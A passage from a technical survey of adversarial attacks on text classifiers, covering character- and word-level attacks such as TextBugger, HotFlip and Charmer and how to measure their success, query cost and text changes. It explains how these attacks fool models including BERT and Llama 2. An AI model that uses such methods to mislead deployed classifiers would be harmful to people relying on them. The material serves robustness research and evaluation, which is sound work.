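- replace a letter with a similar-looking character, such as "0" for "o", or with a neighbouring key;
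- replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in an embedding.

TextBugger can replace whole words as well as misspell them, so some of its successes may be ordinary word replacements. Its results therefore do not measure how well a classifier copes with misspellings unless they are broken down by type of edit.

TextAttack's recipe uses only similar-looking characters for the fourth kind of edit, not neighbouring keys. For whole words it uses the counter-fitted embeddings, whereas the paper used GloVe, a standard set of embeddings that does not separate synonyms from antonyms. The paper requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the sentences. The recipe also uses 0.8, but by default TextAttack applies it to the angular measure 1 − θ/π. This permits angles up to 36 degrees, a cosine of 0.81, so the two thresholds are nearly the same. Unlike the recipes for TextFooler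 and BAE, this one also checks similarity for texts of fewer than 15 words.

HotFlip (2017) is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose the replacement itself. If **g** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector of the current character *a*, then replacing *a* with *b* should raise the loss by about

$$(\mathbf{v}_b - \mathbf{v}_a) \cdot \mathbf{g}$$

where **v**ₐ and **v**_b are the vectors of the two characters. The attack can therefore compare all possible flips after one backward pass, without a separate query for each. To combine several flips it uses beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at every step where greedy search keeps one.

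The original HotFlip flips letters, so it requires a model that processes text letter by letter, unlike BERT or a word-based LSTM. The paper also describes a word-level version that applies the same formula to word vectors. TextAttack provides only this version, so its HotFlip results belong with the word-level attacks in a comparison table. The TextAttack recipe keeps ten partial solutions during the search and changes at most two words. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the original and replacement words, which must also have the same part of speech.

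Pruthi and others (2019) restrict the attacker to plausible typing errors: swapping neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or hitting an adjacent key. They were mainly interested in a defence, a model that guesses the intended word before the classifier sees the text. The recipe ignores words below a minimum length and by default changes only one word per text. Because of this limit, it can test the possible errors throughout the text without first ranking words by importance. If the first and last letters stay fixed, "hopeful" allows four swaps and five deletions, plus a larger number of additions and wrong keys. A low success rate for this attack may reflect the one-word limit more than the classifier's robustness. In the invented example, joy would stay ahead of fear even if "hopeful" were removed.

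*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers had neglected these attacks because gradient methods are hard to apply to characters and many people believed that defences could easily stop misspellings. Its attack, Charmer, relies only on querying the victim model. It tests the positions in a text to find where an edit would do the most damage, tries the available characters at the most promising ones, keeps the best single edit and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of edits. DeepWordBug picks its letters at random, so it can miss a damaging misspelling that Charmer would find. The paper reports high success rates against both BERT and the much larger Llama 2, with altered texts that remain very similar to the originals. Older character-level results may therefore understate how easily misspellings alone can fool a transformer.

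Unlike the others, the last type of attack leaves the text looking unchanged. TextAttack's recipe for the Bad Characters attack can insert invisible characters, use look-alikes from other alphabets, or add control characters that delete or reorder text on the screen. These characters are relatively easy to remove before classification because ordinary English tweets rarely need them.

### The attacks side by side

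The table lists the main settings and notes where the recipe differs from the paper in ways that affect the comparison. "Outputs" means the attack needs the victim's probabilities, and "gradients" means it needs the weights. All the recipes also leave stop words unchanged.

| Attack | Access | Source of candidates | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Outputs | 50 nearest words, counter-fitted embeddings | Word cosine 0.7 (paper) or 0.5 (recipe); part of speech; sentence similarity | Greedy, ranked by deletion |
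| PWWS | Outputs | WordNet synonyms | No similarity check | Greedy, ranked by saliency times probability change |
| BAE | Outputs | 50 guesses from BERT; insertions in the paper only | Part of speech; sentence cosine 0.8 (paper) or 0.936 (recipe) | Greedy, ranked by deletion |
| BERT-Attack | Outputs | 48 suggestions from BERT (paper) or 8 (current recipe) | 40% of words; sentence cosine varies by dataset (paper) or 0.2 (recipe) | Greedy, ranked by masking |
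| CLARE | Outputs | Distilled RoBERTa: replace, insert, merge | Sentence cosine 0.7 | Greedy over all positions |
| A2T | Gradients | Counter-fitted embeddings or a masked language model | Word and sentence similarity | Greedy, ranked by gradient |
| Genetic | Outputs | 8 nearest words, counter-fitted embeddings | 20% of words; word distance; language model | 60 texts, up to 20 rounds |
| Particle swarm | Outputs | HowNet words with the same sememes | Part of speech; no similarity check | 60 texts, up to 20 rounds |
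| DeepWordBug | Outputs | Random letter edits | Edit distance 30 | Greedy, ranked |
| TextBugger | Outputs | Letter edits and 5 nearest words | Sentence similarity 0.8: cosine (paper) or angular (recipe) | Greedy, ranked |
| HotFlip | Gradients | Letters or words (paper), words only (recipe) | Recipe: two words, word cosine 0.8, part of speech | Beam search |
| Pruthi and others | Outputs | Typing errors | Minimum word length; one word by default | Greedy over all positions |
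| Charmer | Outputs | Characters at the most promising positions | Maximum number of edits | Greedy, one character at a time |

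## Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Running any of these attacks on a sample of texts gives three counts: texts the classifier mislabelled before the attack, texts on which the attack succeeded, and texts on which it failed. Researchers calculate an attack success rate, an accuracy under attack, or both from these counts. Papers define these fractions differently, and a ranking of architectures can depend on the definition.

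### The two formulas

Let *N* be the number of texts in the sample, *n*_c the number that the victim labels correctly before the attack, and *n*_s the number of those on which the attack changes the answer to a wrong one. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{n_c}{N}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{n_s}{n_c}, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{n_c - n_s}{N}$$

Taking *n*_c out of the last numerator connects the three:

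$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{n_c}{N}\left(1 - \frac{n_s}{n_c}\right) = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the same relation for image classifiers. It also holds for published results on text. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, attacked a GPT-2 language model they had fine-tuned to detect gender bias. Its clean accuracy was 0.780 and A2T's success rate was 0.254. Multiplying 0.780 by (1 − 0.254) gives 0.582, the accuracy under attack that they report.

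The relation is exact only if the attack skips texts the classifier already mislabels and all three figures come from the same sample. *GenFighter* (2024), which presents a defence against text attacks, measures clean accuracy on the entire test set. If a researcher does this but attacks only a sample, the product will be slightly off. A large mismatch usually means that the paper uses another definition.

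### How the measures can disagree

Suppose model A has a clean accuracy of 94 per cent and an attack success rate of 60 per cent, while model B has 88 and 58 per cent. Accuracy under attack is then 0.94 × 0.40 = 37.6 per cent for A and 0.88 × 0.42 = 37.0 per cent for B. B looks more robust by attack success rate, but its accuracy under attack is lower.

Turbal and colleagues report a case in which the two metrics rank models differently. On the same gender-bias data, A2T succeeded more often against RoBERTa-large (0.269) than against the GPT-2 model (0.254), but RoBERTa-large still had the higher accuracy under attack (0.590 against 0.582) because it started from a higher clean accuracy, 0.807. They warn that a change in training can raise accuracy under attack while making the model less robust, if clean accuracy rises enough.

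The success rate also has a weakness, because it is calculated only on the texts a model classifies correctly before the attack, and these differ between models. In a sample of 1,000 texts, A labels 940 correctly and B 880. Suppose A gets all of B's 880 right, plus 60 harder ones. A probably classifies those 60 by a narrow margin, so they are easy to attack. If the attack succeeds on all 60, the other 504 of its 564 successes against A fall among the 880 shared texts, a success rate of 57.3 per cent. A is then slightly more robust than B on the texts both classify correctly, and the attack's higher overall success rate against A comes entirely from texts that B had already got wrong.

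Accuracy under attack measures how many of a classifier's labels are still correct after an attack. The attack success rate is more useful for judging whether one architecture is easier to fool than another, preferably on texts that both models label correctly.

### What goes in the denominator

The table applies several definitions to two invented runs of 1,000 texts. The first is the earlier example from the Emotion dataset, with 970 correct labels and 776 successful attacks. The second has 360 correct labels and 288 successful attacks. Its clean accuracy of 36 per cent matches what BERT reached on GoEmotions by the strict measure.

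| Calculation | Emotion | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|
| Successes ÷ correctly labelled texts | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Successes ÷ all texts | 77.6% | 28.8% |
| (Successes + texts already wrong) ÷ all texts | 80.6% | 92.8% |
| Surviving texts ÷ all texts | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Surviving texts ÷ correctly labelled texts | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Attack success rates differ in how they count texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The choice hardly matters on the Emotion dataset, because the classifier initially labels nearly every text correctly. On GoEmotions, it can make the success rate for the same run 29, 80 or 93 per cent.

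Most papers use the definition in the first row. *SoundBreak* (2026), on attacks that alter the audio given to multimedia models, explains that leaving out inputs the model already got wrong keeps its ordinary errors from inflating the rate. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides by all the texts in the sample, as in the second row. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses "attack success rate" to mean the drop in accuracy, which gives the same number as the second row (97.0 − 19.4 = 77.6).

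The definition of accuracy under attack also varies. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the success rate. If that rate covers only correctly labelled texts, the result is the last row of the table, which does not take clean accuracy into account.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also counts only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Its training method is meant to make LSTMs and convolutional networks harder to fool. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, its convolutional network has a clean accuracy of 79.4 per cent and an "accuracy under attack" of 92.3 per cent against the particle swarm attack. Under the usual definition, accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. Multiplying the two figures converts the score to that definition and gives 73.3 per cent. In the same results, an older method, GBM, has a clean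 accuracy of 90.2 per cent and a reported accuracy under attack of 84.3 per cent, which converts to 76.0 per cent. The newer method's 8-point lead in the published table therefore becomes a deficit of almost 3 points after the conversion.

Even this conversion is uncertain. The GBM figures already appear in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), which describes the attacked texts as a random sample of the test set and doesn't mention leaving out misclassified ones. If the sample included them, 84.3 is already an accuracy under attack, and GBM's lead on IMDB is larger. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, the ranking depends on whether they were included. Against PWWS, the newer method has an accuracy under attack of 63.3 × 0.886 = 56.1 per cent. GBM's is 66.2 per cent if its figure covers the whole sample,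 or 48.2 per cent if it covers only correctly classified texts.

A researcher who also attacks texts the classifier already gets wrong must define success for them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions: the model's answer changes, the answer differs from the original text's true label, or the answer differs from the altered text's true label. If a model labels a sad tweet "fear" before the attack and "sadness" after it, the attack succeeds by the first definition, although the model is now right. The second definition would count the model's original mistake as a success before anyone changed the text. The third requires the true label of the altered text, which the valid success rate takes into account by counting only successes that preserve the label. The three definitions give nearly the same results when the classifier is accurate and small changes don't alter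 the true label. However, classifiers are not accurate on GoEmotions, and it is doubtful that word replacements preserve the true label.

Skipped texts and timeouts raise a similar problem. *SemRoDe* (2024) follows the TextAttack library's formulas, in which a "skipped" text is one that the victim model mislabelled before the attack. Skipped texts count in the denominator of accuracy under attack but not in the denominator of the success rate. Another researcher might also skip texts in which the attack finds no word it is allowed to change. Counting those texts as failures instead lowers the success rate.

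A timeout is an attack that runs out of computing time before it succeeds or exhausts its options. Suppose 50 of the 194 surviving texts in the Emotion example were timeouts. Counting them as failures leaves the success rate at 776 out of 970, or 80.0 per cent. Dropping them gives 776 out of 920, or 84.3 per cent. If all 50 attacks would have succeeded with more time, the rate would have been 85.2 per cent. Timeouts also distort comparisons between architectures, because a large transformer takes longer to process each query than a bag-of-words model. With the same time limit, the transformer will have more timeouts and look more robust only because it is slower. Limiting the number of queries instead of the time avoids this problem.

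### One point on a curve

The attack on "i am feeling hopeful about tomorrow" in the previous section succeeded on its thirteenth query. With a query budget of 12, the program would have recorded a failure against the same victim. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of queries the attack needs to fool the victim on text *i*, with *q*ᵢ infinite if it never does. The success rate at a budget of *B* queries is then

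$$\text{success rate}(B) = \frac{\text{number of correctly labelled texts with } q_i \le B}{n_c}$$

The success rate can only rise as *B* grows. A researcher who runs the attack once without a limit and records every *q*ᵢ can draw the whole curve of success rate against *B*. The curves of two victims may cross. Suppose an attack fools one victim on 60 per cent of texts within 50 queries and 85 per cent within 500, and fools another on 40 per cent within 50 queries and 90 per cent within 500. The second victim is more robust at 50 queries but less robust at 500.

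Papers set very different limits on the number of queries an attack can make. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* notes that a lower limit gives higher accuracy under attack and that the field has no established protocol. It sets no limit, to make the test as hard as possible for the defences. *SemRoDe* caps queries at the number of words in the text times the number of candidate substitutes per word. With 50 candidates per word, this allows at most 950 queries for a 19-word tweet.

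*SemRoDe* also limits changes to 30 per cent of the words. This would have stopped the "hopeful" attack, which changed two words out of six. Garg and Ramakrishnan measured the effect of such limits with BAE and TextFooler on TREC, a set of short questions sorted by type. The classifiers were fairly robust when the attacks could change up to 20 per cent of the words, and the attacks stopped becoming more effective at a limit of around 40 to 50 per cent. Half of a TREC question is only three or four words, so the attacks reached nearly their full effect within four changed words. Tweets are longer, but a percentage limit still allows one change in a very short tweet and several in a long one.

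Looser constraints on the substitutes also raise the success rate. *SemRoDe* reports that allowing more candidates per word can lower the victim's confidence further, but often changes the text's meaning. Some of the extra successes under looser constraints will therefore be texts that no longer express the original emotion. Unlike the query curve, curves for word limits and constraints usually need a new run for each setting, because the search may proceed differently when different changes are permitted.

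### When nearly every attack succeeds

When an attack succeeds on nearly every text, its success rate no longer separates models. Bouri and Saoud used PWWS to attack a convolutional network and a BiLSTM, both with ordinary training. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 0.6 per cent for the convolutional network and 0.2 per cent for the BiLSTM, a difference too small to rank the architectures. On Yahoo! Answers, where the attack succeeded less often, the figures were 6.8 and 12.2 per cent. IMDB's long film reviews give an attacker many words to try, so the attack succeeds almost every time against both models.

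One remedy is to hold the success rate constant and compare how much the attacker must change the input to reach it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do this for images by finding the smallest distortion that fools the model on each image, then reporting the level that is enough for 90 per cent of them. On small food photographs, fooling ResNet-50, a standard network, took a mean squared change of 0.0000135 per pixel value. After adversarial training, it took 0.000316, about 23 times as much. An attack with no limit on distortion could have fooled both versions nearly every time and hidden this difference.

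For text, the equivalent is the number of queries or changed words needed to fool the victim on 90 per cent of the texts. If an attack never reaches 90 per cent, 50 per cent could be used instead. Some papers partly do this by reporting the average number of queries next to the success rate, as *GenFighter* does, on the reasoning that an attacker needs more queries to fool a more robust model.

### What a failed attack leaves open

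A low attack success rate is weaker evidence of robustness than a high one is of vulnerability. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by submitting the text to the classifier, but a greedy search that fails may have missed a combination of changes that works.

Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked a convolutional network on film-review sentences with two versions of BAE. Accuracy was 20.8 per cent under the version that only replaces words and 15.6 per cent under the version that can replace or insert words. They also report that 12.4 per cent of all the test texts fell to the second version but not to the first, so only 8.4 per cent (20.8 minus 12.4) survived both attacks.

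The second version of the attack had all the options of the first and more, but only the simpler version succeeded on about 7 per cent of all the test texts, probably because an early insertion led the greedy search to different changes. Researchers who have run several attacks can therefore get a tighter estimate of accuracy under attack by counting a text as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Here that estimate is 8.4 per cent, well below the accuracy under either attack alone.

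Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. The researcher fixes a set of permitted substitutes for each word, such as its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding. A text is certified if no combination of these substitutes can change the victim's label. With eight substitutes for each of 19 words, a tweet has 9¹⁹ versions, more than a billion billion, which is too many to test one by one. Interval bound propagation, a common method, instead calculates a lower and an upper bound for every number inside the network that hold for all versions. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no permitted version can fool the victim.

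The intervals are usually wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify many texts that no substitution would in fact change. For a fixed set of permitted changes, the true robust accuracy lies between the two measurements:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes. Bouri and Saoud point out that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, and real attackers can choose others. A certificate for synonyms also doesn't cover misspellings. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3 per cent "certified robust accuracy" for GBM on IMDB, but in their results that number is the accuracy left after the particle swarm attack. Their method does bound mathematically how far the output can move, but 84.3 per cent is a test result and could fall under a stronger attack.

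### Sampling error and paired tests

Because attacks are slow, most papers run them on a few hundred or a thousand texts, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* attacked texts, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 90 per cent on 500 texts, the standard error is 0.0134 and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. Quadrupling the sample to 2,000 texts would halve the margin to 1.3 points.

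The formula is unreliable when the success rate is close to 100 per cent. If an attack succeeds on all 500 texts, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though no text could survive. A common rule for this case puts the upper limit on the survival rate at about 3/*n*, so up to 0.6 per cent of texts might still survive.

*SemRoDe* evaluates each model on 500 texts and runs each experiment once. In one experiment it varies the strength of its defence and attacks BERT with TextFooler on film-review sentences. Accuracy under attack is 39.6 per cent at a strength of 0.5 and 39.4 per cent at a strength of 1. That difference is one text out of 500, and each figure has an interval of about plus or minus 4.3 points. The undefended model keeps 13.8 per cent, and the gain over it is far too large for sampling error to explain. The intervals account only for the choice of texts. They leave out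 the variation from retraining the victim model or repeating an attack that makes random choices.

Comparing two models using separate samples is less precise than measuring one, since both figures vary. Suppose an attack succeeds on 450 of 500 texts (90 per cent) against model A and 435 of 500 (87 per cent) against model B. If the samples are independent, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.9 points, so it could easily be chance.

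If both models faced the same 500 texts, all of which both had labelled correctly, the researcher can do better with a paired test. She sorts the texts by what happened to each model:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fooled both models | 430 | 400 |
| Attack fooled only A | 20 | 50 |
| Attack fooled only B | 5 | 35 |
| Attack fooled neither | 45 | 15 |

Both columns give 450 successes against A and 435 against B. Texts on which the models had the same outcome reveal nothing about which is easier to fool, so McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, uses only the other two counts. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of those texts would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a coin. With *b* texts on which the attack fooled only A and *c* on which it fooled only B, the test statistic is

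$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 per cent level. In the first case it is 15²/25 = 9.0, which is good evidence that A is more vulnerable. In the second it is 15²/85 = 2.6, which is not. The published success rates would be identical, so a reader can't run this test without the outcome for each text. When *b* + *c* is small, below about 25, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

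The test can compare success rates only on texts that both models label correctly, and these tend to be the easier ones. It can compare accuracy under attack on every text in the sample, because a text that a model mislabels before the attack counts as an error.

### Texts with several labels

Suppose a GoEmotions comment has the true labels joy and love, and the victim model initially predicts exactly these two. A researcher can define a successful attack in at least three ways. An exact-match rule counts any change to the predicted set as a success. A stricter rule requires the attack to remove at least one true label, and the strictest requires it to remove every true label.

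| Prediction after the attack | Exact match broken | At least one true label lost | Every true label lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy | Success | Success | Failure |
| joy, love, surprise | Success | Failure | Failure |
| joy, anger | Success | Success | Failure |
| anger | Success | Success | Success |
| no label | Success | Success | Success |

A small change in one probability can break an exact match. Suppose a comment's true labels are joy and love, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.52, and the threshold is 0.5. Lowering love to 0.49 is enough, even if joy doesn't change. The attacker can also leave both true labels alone and push any of the other 26 over the threshold. Removing every true label is harder, because joy must also fall below 0.5. The two criteria differ even for comments with a single true label, since adding love to a correct prediction of joy breaks the exact match but doesn't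 remove the true label.

The rule also determines which texts are counted in the denominator. Under exact match, the attack starts only from comments whose full set of labels the victim model predicted correctly. If every true label must disappear, a researcher could start from every comment for which the model predicted at least one true label, which is a larger and harder set.

The search also has to match the definition of success. A greedy attack should target the label whose probability is nearest the threshold if the goal is to break an exact match, or the true label with the highest remaining probability if the goal is to remove every true label. Running the attack with one goal and scoring it by another understates what an attacker could achieve.

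### Differences between emotions

A single success rate pools all the emotions, so the common ones dominate it. Suppose a sample contains 340 correctly labelled tweets for joy and 36 for surprise, roughly their proportions in the Emotion dataset, and an attack succeeds on 70 per cent of the joy tweets and all of the surprise tweets. The pooled rate for these two classes is 274 out of 376, or 73 per cent, which barely reflects the classifier's failure on every attacked surprise tweet.

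Averaging the class rates, as *SAIPAS* (2025) does for classifiers of radar images, gives surprise the same weight as joy and changes the figure to 85 per cent. The average still doesn't show which emotion is weak. Two architectures could both average 85 per cent, with one nearly always missing anger under attack and the other nearly always missing joy. The first would be much worse for a content moderator looking for angry posts.

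Class averages are also noisier, because the smallest classes count as much as the largest. A success rate of 90 per cent on 36 tweets has a 95 per cent interval of about 10 points on either side. The GoEmotions test set has only six grief comments. Even if the victim labelled all six correctly and the attack succeeded on five, a 95 per cent interval suited to small samples would run from about 44 to 97 per cent. A table of results by emotion therefore needs the number of attacked texts next to each rate.

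## Measures of how much the text was changed

An attack that swaps one word per tweet can have the same success rate as one that rewrites a quarter of each tweet. Papers therefore also report how far the altered texts are from the originals and how fluent they are. *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) uses five measures: modification rate, semantic similarity, word overlap, perplexity and added grammar errors. Other papers add the character edit distance, or the number of queries, which measures the attacker's effort.

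### Counting words and characters

The modification rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changed. Each replacement, insertion or removal normally counts as one change:

$$\text{modification rate} = \frac{\text{replacements} + \text{insertions} + \text{removals}}{\text{number of words in the original}}$$

The character edit distance counts changed characters instead of words. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, convert this distance *d* into a similarity between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the length of the longer text:

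$$\text{character similarity}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) include a table of the edits that several attacks made to a five-word text from the Emotion dataset, "made a wonderful new friend". BAE changed "wonderful" to "nasty", and the paper's own attack changed it to "lovely". Both edits fooled DistilBERT. The table also includes an invented misspelling that ends in the digit 1.

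| "wonderful" becomes | Words changed | Character edits | Character similarity | Words kept | Word pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 1 of 5 | 7 | 0.74 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| nasty | 1 of 5 | 8 | 0.70 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| wonderfu1 | 1 of 5 | 1 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |

The modification rate is 20 per cent in every row, although the text still expresses joy with "lovely" but not with "nasty". Edit distance distinguishes the misspelling from the other two changes, which makes it useful for character-level attacks, but it barely distinguishes those two from each other. It can even be smaller for an opposite than for a synonym, since changing "happy" to "unhappy" takes two edits and changing it to "joyful" takes six.

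The last two columns are the basis of ROUGE, a family of scores that researchers first used to compare automatic summaries with human ones. ROUGE-*n* counts runs of *n* consecutive words:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{runs of } n \text{ words that both texts contain}}{\text{runs of } n \text{ words in the original}}$$

ROUGE-1 is 0.8 and ROUGE-2 is 0.5 for all three edits, because replacing one word in the middle of a text breaks two pairs of adjacent words. Insertions are a harder case. Adding "less" before "hopeful" in "i am feeling hopeful about tomorrow" removes the hope but leaves ROUGE-1 at 1.0 and ROUGE-2 at 0.8.

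ROUGE scores depend heavily on which variant is used. The 2023 paper by Ni and colleagues reports a ROUGE score of 0.64 and a modification rate of 7.3 per cent for its own attack against DistilBERT on the Emotion dataset. At that modification rate, ROUGE-1 should be about 0.93 and ROUGE-2 about 0.84. The paper does not name the variant it used, so its scores can be compared with one another but not with those of other papers.

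A modification rate also depends on whether the attack undoes changes it didn't need. Greedy search keeps every change it makes on the way to a success, even unnecessary ones. The attack in the 2024 paper by Ni and colleagues adds a step that tries to restore original words. Against DistilBERT on the Emotion dataset, this step reduced the modification rate from 8.5 to 7.1 per cent, while the success rate stayed at about 97 per cent. On news texts, it also reduced the modification rates of five other attacks. The number of words an attack changed is therefore only an upper limit on the number it needed to change.

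### The effect of text length

Changing one word alters a much larger share of a tweet than of a film review. The mean lengths below come from the 2024 paper by Ni and colleagues. The modification rates are the lowest and highest averages in their 2023 paper for nine attack methods against BERT-type models.

| Dataset | Mean length in words | One word as a share | Modification rates | Approximate number of words |
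|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 19.14 | 5.2% | 7.3–12.0% | 1.4–2.3 |
| IMDB | 279.48 | 0.4% | 5.9–9.2% | 16–26 |

The attacks changed a slightly smaller percentage of the words in the film reviews than in the tweets, but about eleven times as many words. The Emotion percentages also cannot fall much lower, because changing a single word in a tweet of average length changes 5.2 per cent of it. The difference between 7 and 8 per cent on this dataset is about a fifth of a word per tweet.

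Converting these percentages to numbers of words is approximate because papers average the percentages of individual texts. If an attack changes one word in a five-word tweet and one in a 33-word tweet, the rates are 20 and 3 per cent, which average 11.5 per cent. However, the attack changed only 5.3 per cent of the 38 words. A few very short texts can raise the average considerably, so it helps to report the mean number of changed words as well.

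A percentage limit also allows fewer changes in shorter texts. In the TREC questions used by Garg and Ramakrishnan, 50 per cent was only three or four words. Ni and colleagues (2023) count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 25 per cent of the text. Under this rule, no attack can succeed on a text of four words or fewer, while an attack on an average film review can change up to 69 words. A classifier may therefore look more robust on very short texts simply because the rule allows no edits to them.

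### Similarity of meaning

Researchers use semantic similarity scores to catch what counting misses. The score is usually the cosine for the two sentence vectors, **u** and **v**:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The 2023 paper by Ni and colleagues reports average Universal Sentence Encoder similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.92 for successful attacks on DistilBERT with the Emotion dataset. A score can stay high even when the only changed word is the one that conveys the emotion.

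A much simplified encoder shows why. Suppose it averages the vectors of all *n* words in a text, and these vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An attack replaces one word with another whose vector has cosine *c* with the original word's vector and is at right angles to the rest. The similarity between the two texts is then

$$\frac{n - 1 + c}{n}$$

For a 19-word tweet and an unrelated replacement (*c* = 0), the similarity is 18/19, or 0.95. Even a replacement whose vector points in the opposite direction (*c* = −1) gives 0.89. Antonyms often have similar vectors, so swapping them can give a higher similarity. If "hopeful" and "hopeless" had a cosine of 0.7, it would be 0.98. All three replacements would pass the BAE paper's threshold of 0.8.

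The Universal Sentence Encoder is more sophisticated than an average, but it also summarises a whole text in one vector, and 18 of the 19 words are the same. BAE's results show a similar weakness. When Garg and Ramakrishnan let the attack insert a word after replacing one, the average similarity score for attacks on BERT rose on all four review datasets, for example from 0.77 to 0.83 on Amazon reviews. But human judges recovered the original sentiment less often on all three datasets where they rated both versions. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that the encoder is a poor check of whether the meaning is preserved.

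The score is also biased when the attack uses it to select edits. The new attack in the 2024 paper by Ni and colleagues selects edits partly by their Universal Sentence Encoder similarity, and the paper then uses the same encoder to score similarity in its results. Some of the attack's lead on this measure therefore comes from how it searches. Scoring the finished texts with a different encoder would be fairer.

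### Fluency and grammar

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the word *w*ᵢ the probability *p*(*w*ᵢ) after reading the words before it, the perplexity of a text of *n* words is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i)\right)$$

In practice, the model works with subword tokens. A perplexity of 200 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice between 200 equally likely tokens. Text with lower perplexity counts as more fluent.

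In the 2023 paper by Ni and colleagues, the altered texts have perplexities of 229 to 336 on the Emotion dataset and 60 to 101 on IMDB, again with BERT-type victims. The Emotion texts are tweets, which are probably harder to predict even unaltered, so the higher values don't show that the attacks damaged them more. The increase over the original perplexity would be more informative, but the table doesn't include perplexities for the unaltered texts.

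Even the increase in perplexity is hard to interpret on informal text. The 2024 paper calculates perplexity with a small version of GPT-2, which was trained mainly on web pages with ordinary spelling and capital letters. Tweets in the Emotion dataset have no capitals and contain forms such as "kinda", or "id" for "I'd". If an attack replaces "kinda" with "somewhat", the perplexity may fall, so the altered tweet would count as more fluent than the original even though it sounds less like a tweet.

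Perplexity is also unstable on short texts. Suppose an attack replaces a word of probability 0.01 with one of probability 0.0001, and nothing else changes. Perplexity rises by 26 per cent in a text of 20 tokens, but by only 1.5 per cent in a text of 300.

A fluent text can still have the wrong meaning, as in BAE's "made a nasty new friend". BAE has one of the lowest perplexities on the Emotion dataset, 233 when attacking DistilBERT, compared with 333 for PWWS. It takes its substitutes from a language model, so it naturally does well when another language model scores the result. The WordNet synonyms in PWWS may keep the meaning better but fit the sentence less well.

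The number of added grammar errors has a similar limitation. In both of their papers, Ni, Sun and Liu run LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, on the original and altered text and report the increase in errors. Errors in the original that the attack leaves unchanged, such as a lower-case "i", largely cancel out. But if an attack replaces a nonstandard word with a standard one, the number of errors can fall.

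Two examples from Przybyła and colleagues show that an edit's effect on grammar can differ from its effect on meaning. In one, an attack changed "explain" to "explained" after "attempt to", which is ungrammatical but easy to understand. In the other, an attack in a fact-checking task changed the year of a film from 1986 to 1987, which adds no grammar error but makes a true statement false.

### The number of queries

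Longer texts require more queries because most attacks test every word. In experiments by Przybyła and colleagues, BERT-Attack needed an average of 76 queries per text for single sentences and 910 for whole news articles, across four victim models.

A low query count can mean that the victim is easy to fool or that the attack soon ran out of options. When the victims checked single sentences for propaganda techniques, BAE averaged 33 queries per text but changed the victim's decision on only 21 per cent of them. BERT-Attack used more than twice as many queries and changed 72 per cent of decisions. These averages include failed attacks. Leaving those out would remove many of the longest searches, since a failed attack has to try everything it is allowed to try.

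Computing time is not a substitute for the number of queries. On the Emotion dataset, the 2023 paper by Ni and colleagues reports 0.7 seconds per text for PWWS and 708 seconds for BERT-Attack. But when Przybyła and colleagues tested both attacks on propaganda sentences, PWWS needed more queries than BERT-Attack, 132 against 76. They had turned off the slow step in which BERT-Attack combines subword pieces. That step does not query the victim model, and it may account for most of the time Ni and colleagues measured. The published times are also doubtful. For the faster version of the genetic attack against DistilBERT, the 2023 paper gives 414 seconds and the 2024 paper gives 162, on the same hardware.

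### Averages over successes only

A failed attack leaves no adversarial text to measure, so papers usually average modification rate, similarity and fluency over successful attacks only. This can make a more robust model look easier to fool.

Suppose a researcher runs the same attack on ten texts against models A and B and allows at most five changed words per text.

| Texts | Words changed to fool A | Words changed to fool B |
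|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 each | 1 each |
| 5 and 6 | 2 each | Attack failed |
| 7 to 10 | 3 each | Attack failed |

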